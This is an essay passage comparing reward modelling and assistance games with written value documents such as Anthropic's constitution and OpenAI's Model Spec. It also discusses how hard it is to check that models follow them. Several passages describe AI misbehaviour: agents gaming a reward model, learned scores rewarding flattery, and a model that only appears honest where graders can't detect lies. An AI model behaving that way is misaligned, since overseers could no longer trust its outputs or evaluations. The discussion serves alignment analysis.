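Reward modelling keeps the central idea of the 2015 research priorities, because the goal comes from people and nobody has to write it as a formula. It is otherwise much more limited. Russell and colleagues wanted systems that would learn values at run time. In the usual method, the reward model learns from paid judgements, the language model trains against it, and the score plays no further part when somebody uses the product. Leike and colleagues' plan was closer to the original, because the user would give feedback while the system was learning to act.

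The larger change is the loss of probabilities over goals, which Russell's argument for machines that accept correction depends on. Even the preference-learning paper that the 2015 priorities cited used a method that estimates its own uncertainty. The 2015 worry that a capable agent might manipulate its reward signal also applies in a milder form, because an agent can get a high score from a reward model without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

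Lang and colleagues note that RLHF can be seen as a special case of an assistance problem, in which the person's only possible action is to state a preference. The difference still matters, because this special case leaves out most of the useful parts. The person can't teach or use the off switch, and the machine can't wait. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant's training method, shows that developers can restore some of these parts, though so far only in a building game.

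### Written goals again

AI companies have meanwhile gone back to writing down what they want. In January 2026, Anthropic announced a long document in *Claude's new constitution* that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI model, Claude. According to the document itself, *Claude's Constitution*, its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and it is "the final authority on our vision for Claude". OpenAI has a similar text, the Model Spec, and introduced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

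This looks like the approach that the 2015 research priorities gave up on, but the texts are in ordinary language, not translated into a utility function. Bostrom's programmer couldn't specify happiness because a programming language has no word for it. A language model has learned from text how people use such words, so its developers can write "care" and rely on the model to understand it. Anthropic says it uses terms like "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude, having trained on human text, to reason with human concepts by default.

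The priorities' example of the law applies here too, because these texts also depend on a reader who already shares their background values. Anthropic and OpenAI are betting that training has supplied enough of that background. Anthropic's constitution explains the reasons for its instructions to help supply it, and OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover.

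OpenAI's written rules settle whose wishes count, a question the mathematics of value learning leaves open. As Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the scheme, the company writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their products within those limits, and users direct the model within what is left. The document also settles what the model may learn from a user. When someone compares job offers, the model can apply a preference they mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, if it says so and lets them correct it. This is value learning at run time, much as the 2015 priorities imagined it, on a very small scale. The October version also removed most of the detailed rules on style, because OpenAI wants users' feedback and context to settle such things. But the model must not infer that a user wants a biased answer from what it thinks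 they would like to hear. The user has to ask for one. This written rule is reasonable, since a learned score tends to reward flattery.

People can criticize a written text passage by passage, which they can't do with the millions of numbers in a reward model. Anyone can read OpenAI's Model Spec, disagree with part of it, and see what changed in the public log of revisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one line by line. He found them similar in philosophy and in practice, and objected that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about difficult cases.

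It is much harder to check whether the model has learned what is in the text, and both companies admit it may not have. Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and promises to be open about the gaps, for example in the reports it publishes with its models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, and that the company is exploring new training methods to help them internalise its principles. Anthropic also says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so the published text doesn't cover everything the company builds.

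Outsiders can test a released model by giving it situations that the text covers and comparing its answers with the text. This is worth doing because it catches plain violations, but the answers alone may not show whether a model has learned to be honest or only to look honest to its graders. Two such models will pass the same tests wherever the graders can spot a lie, and will differ only where they can't. To tell them apart, somebody would have to see more of what the model did than its graders saw during training, and the public depends on the companies that wrote the texts for most of that evidence.
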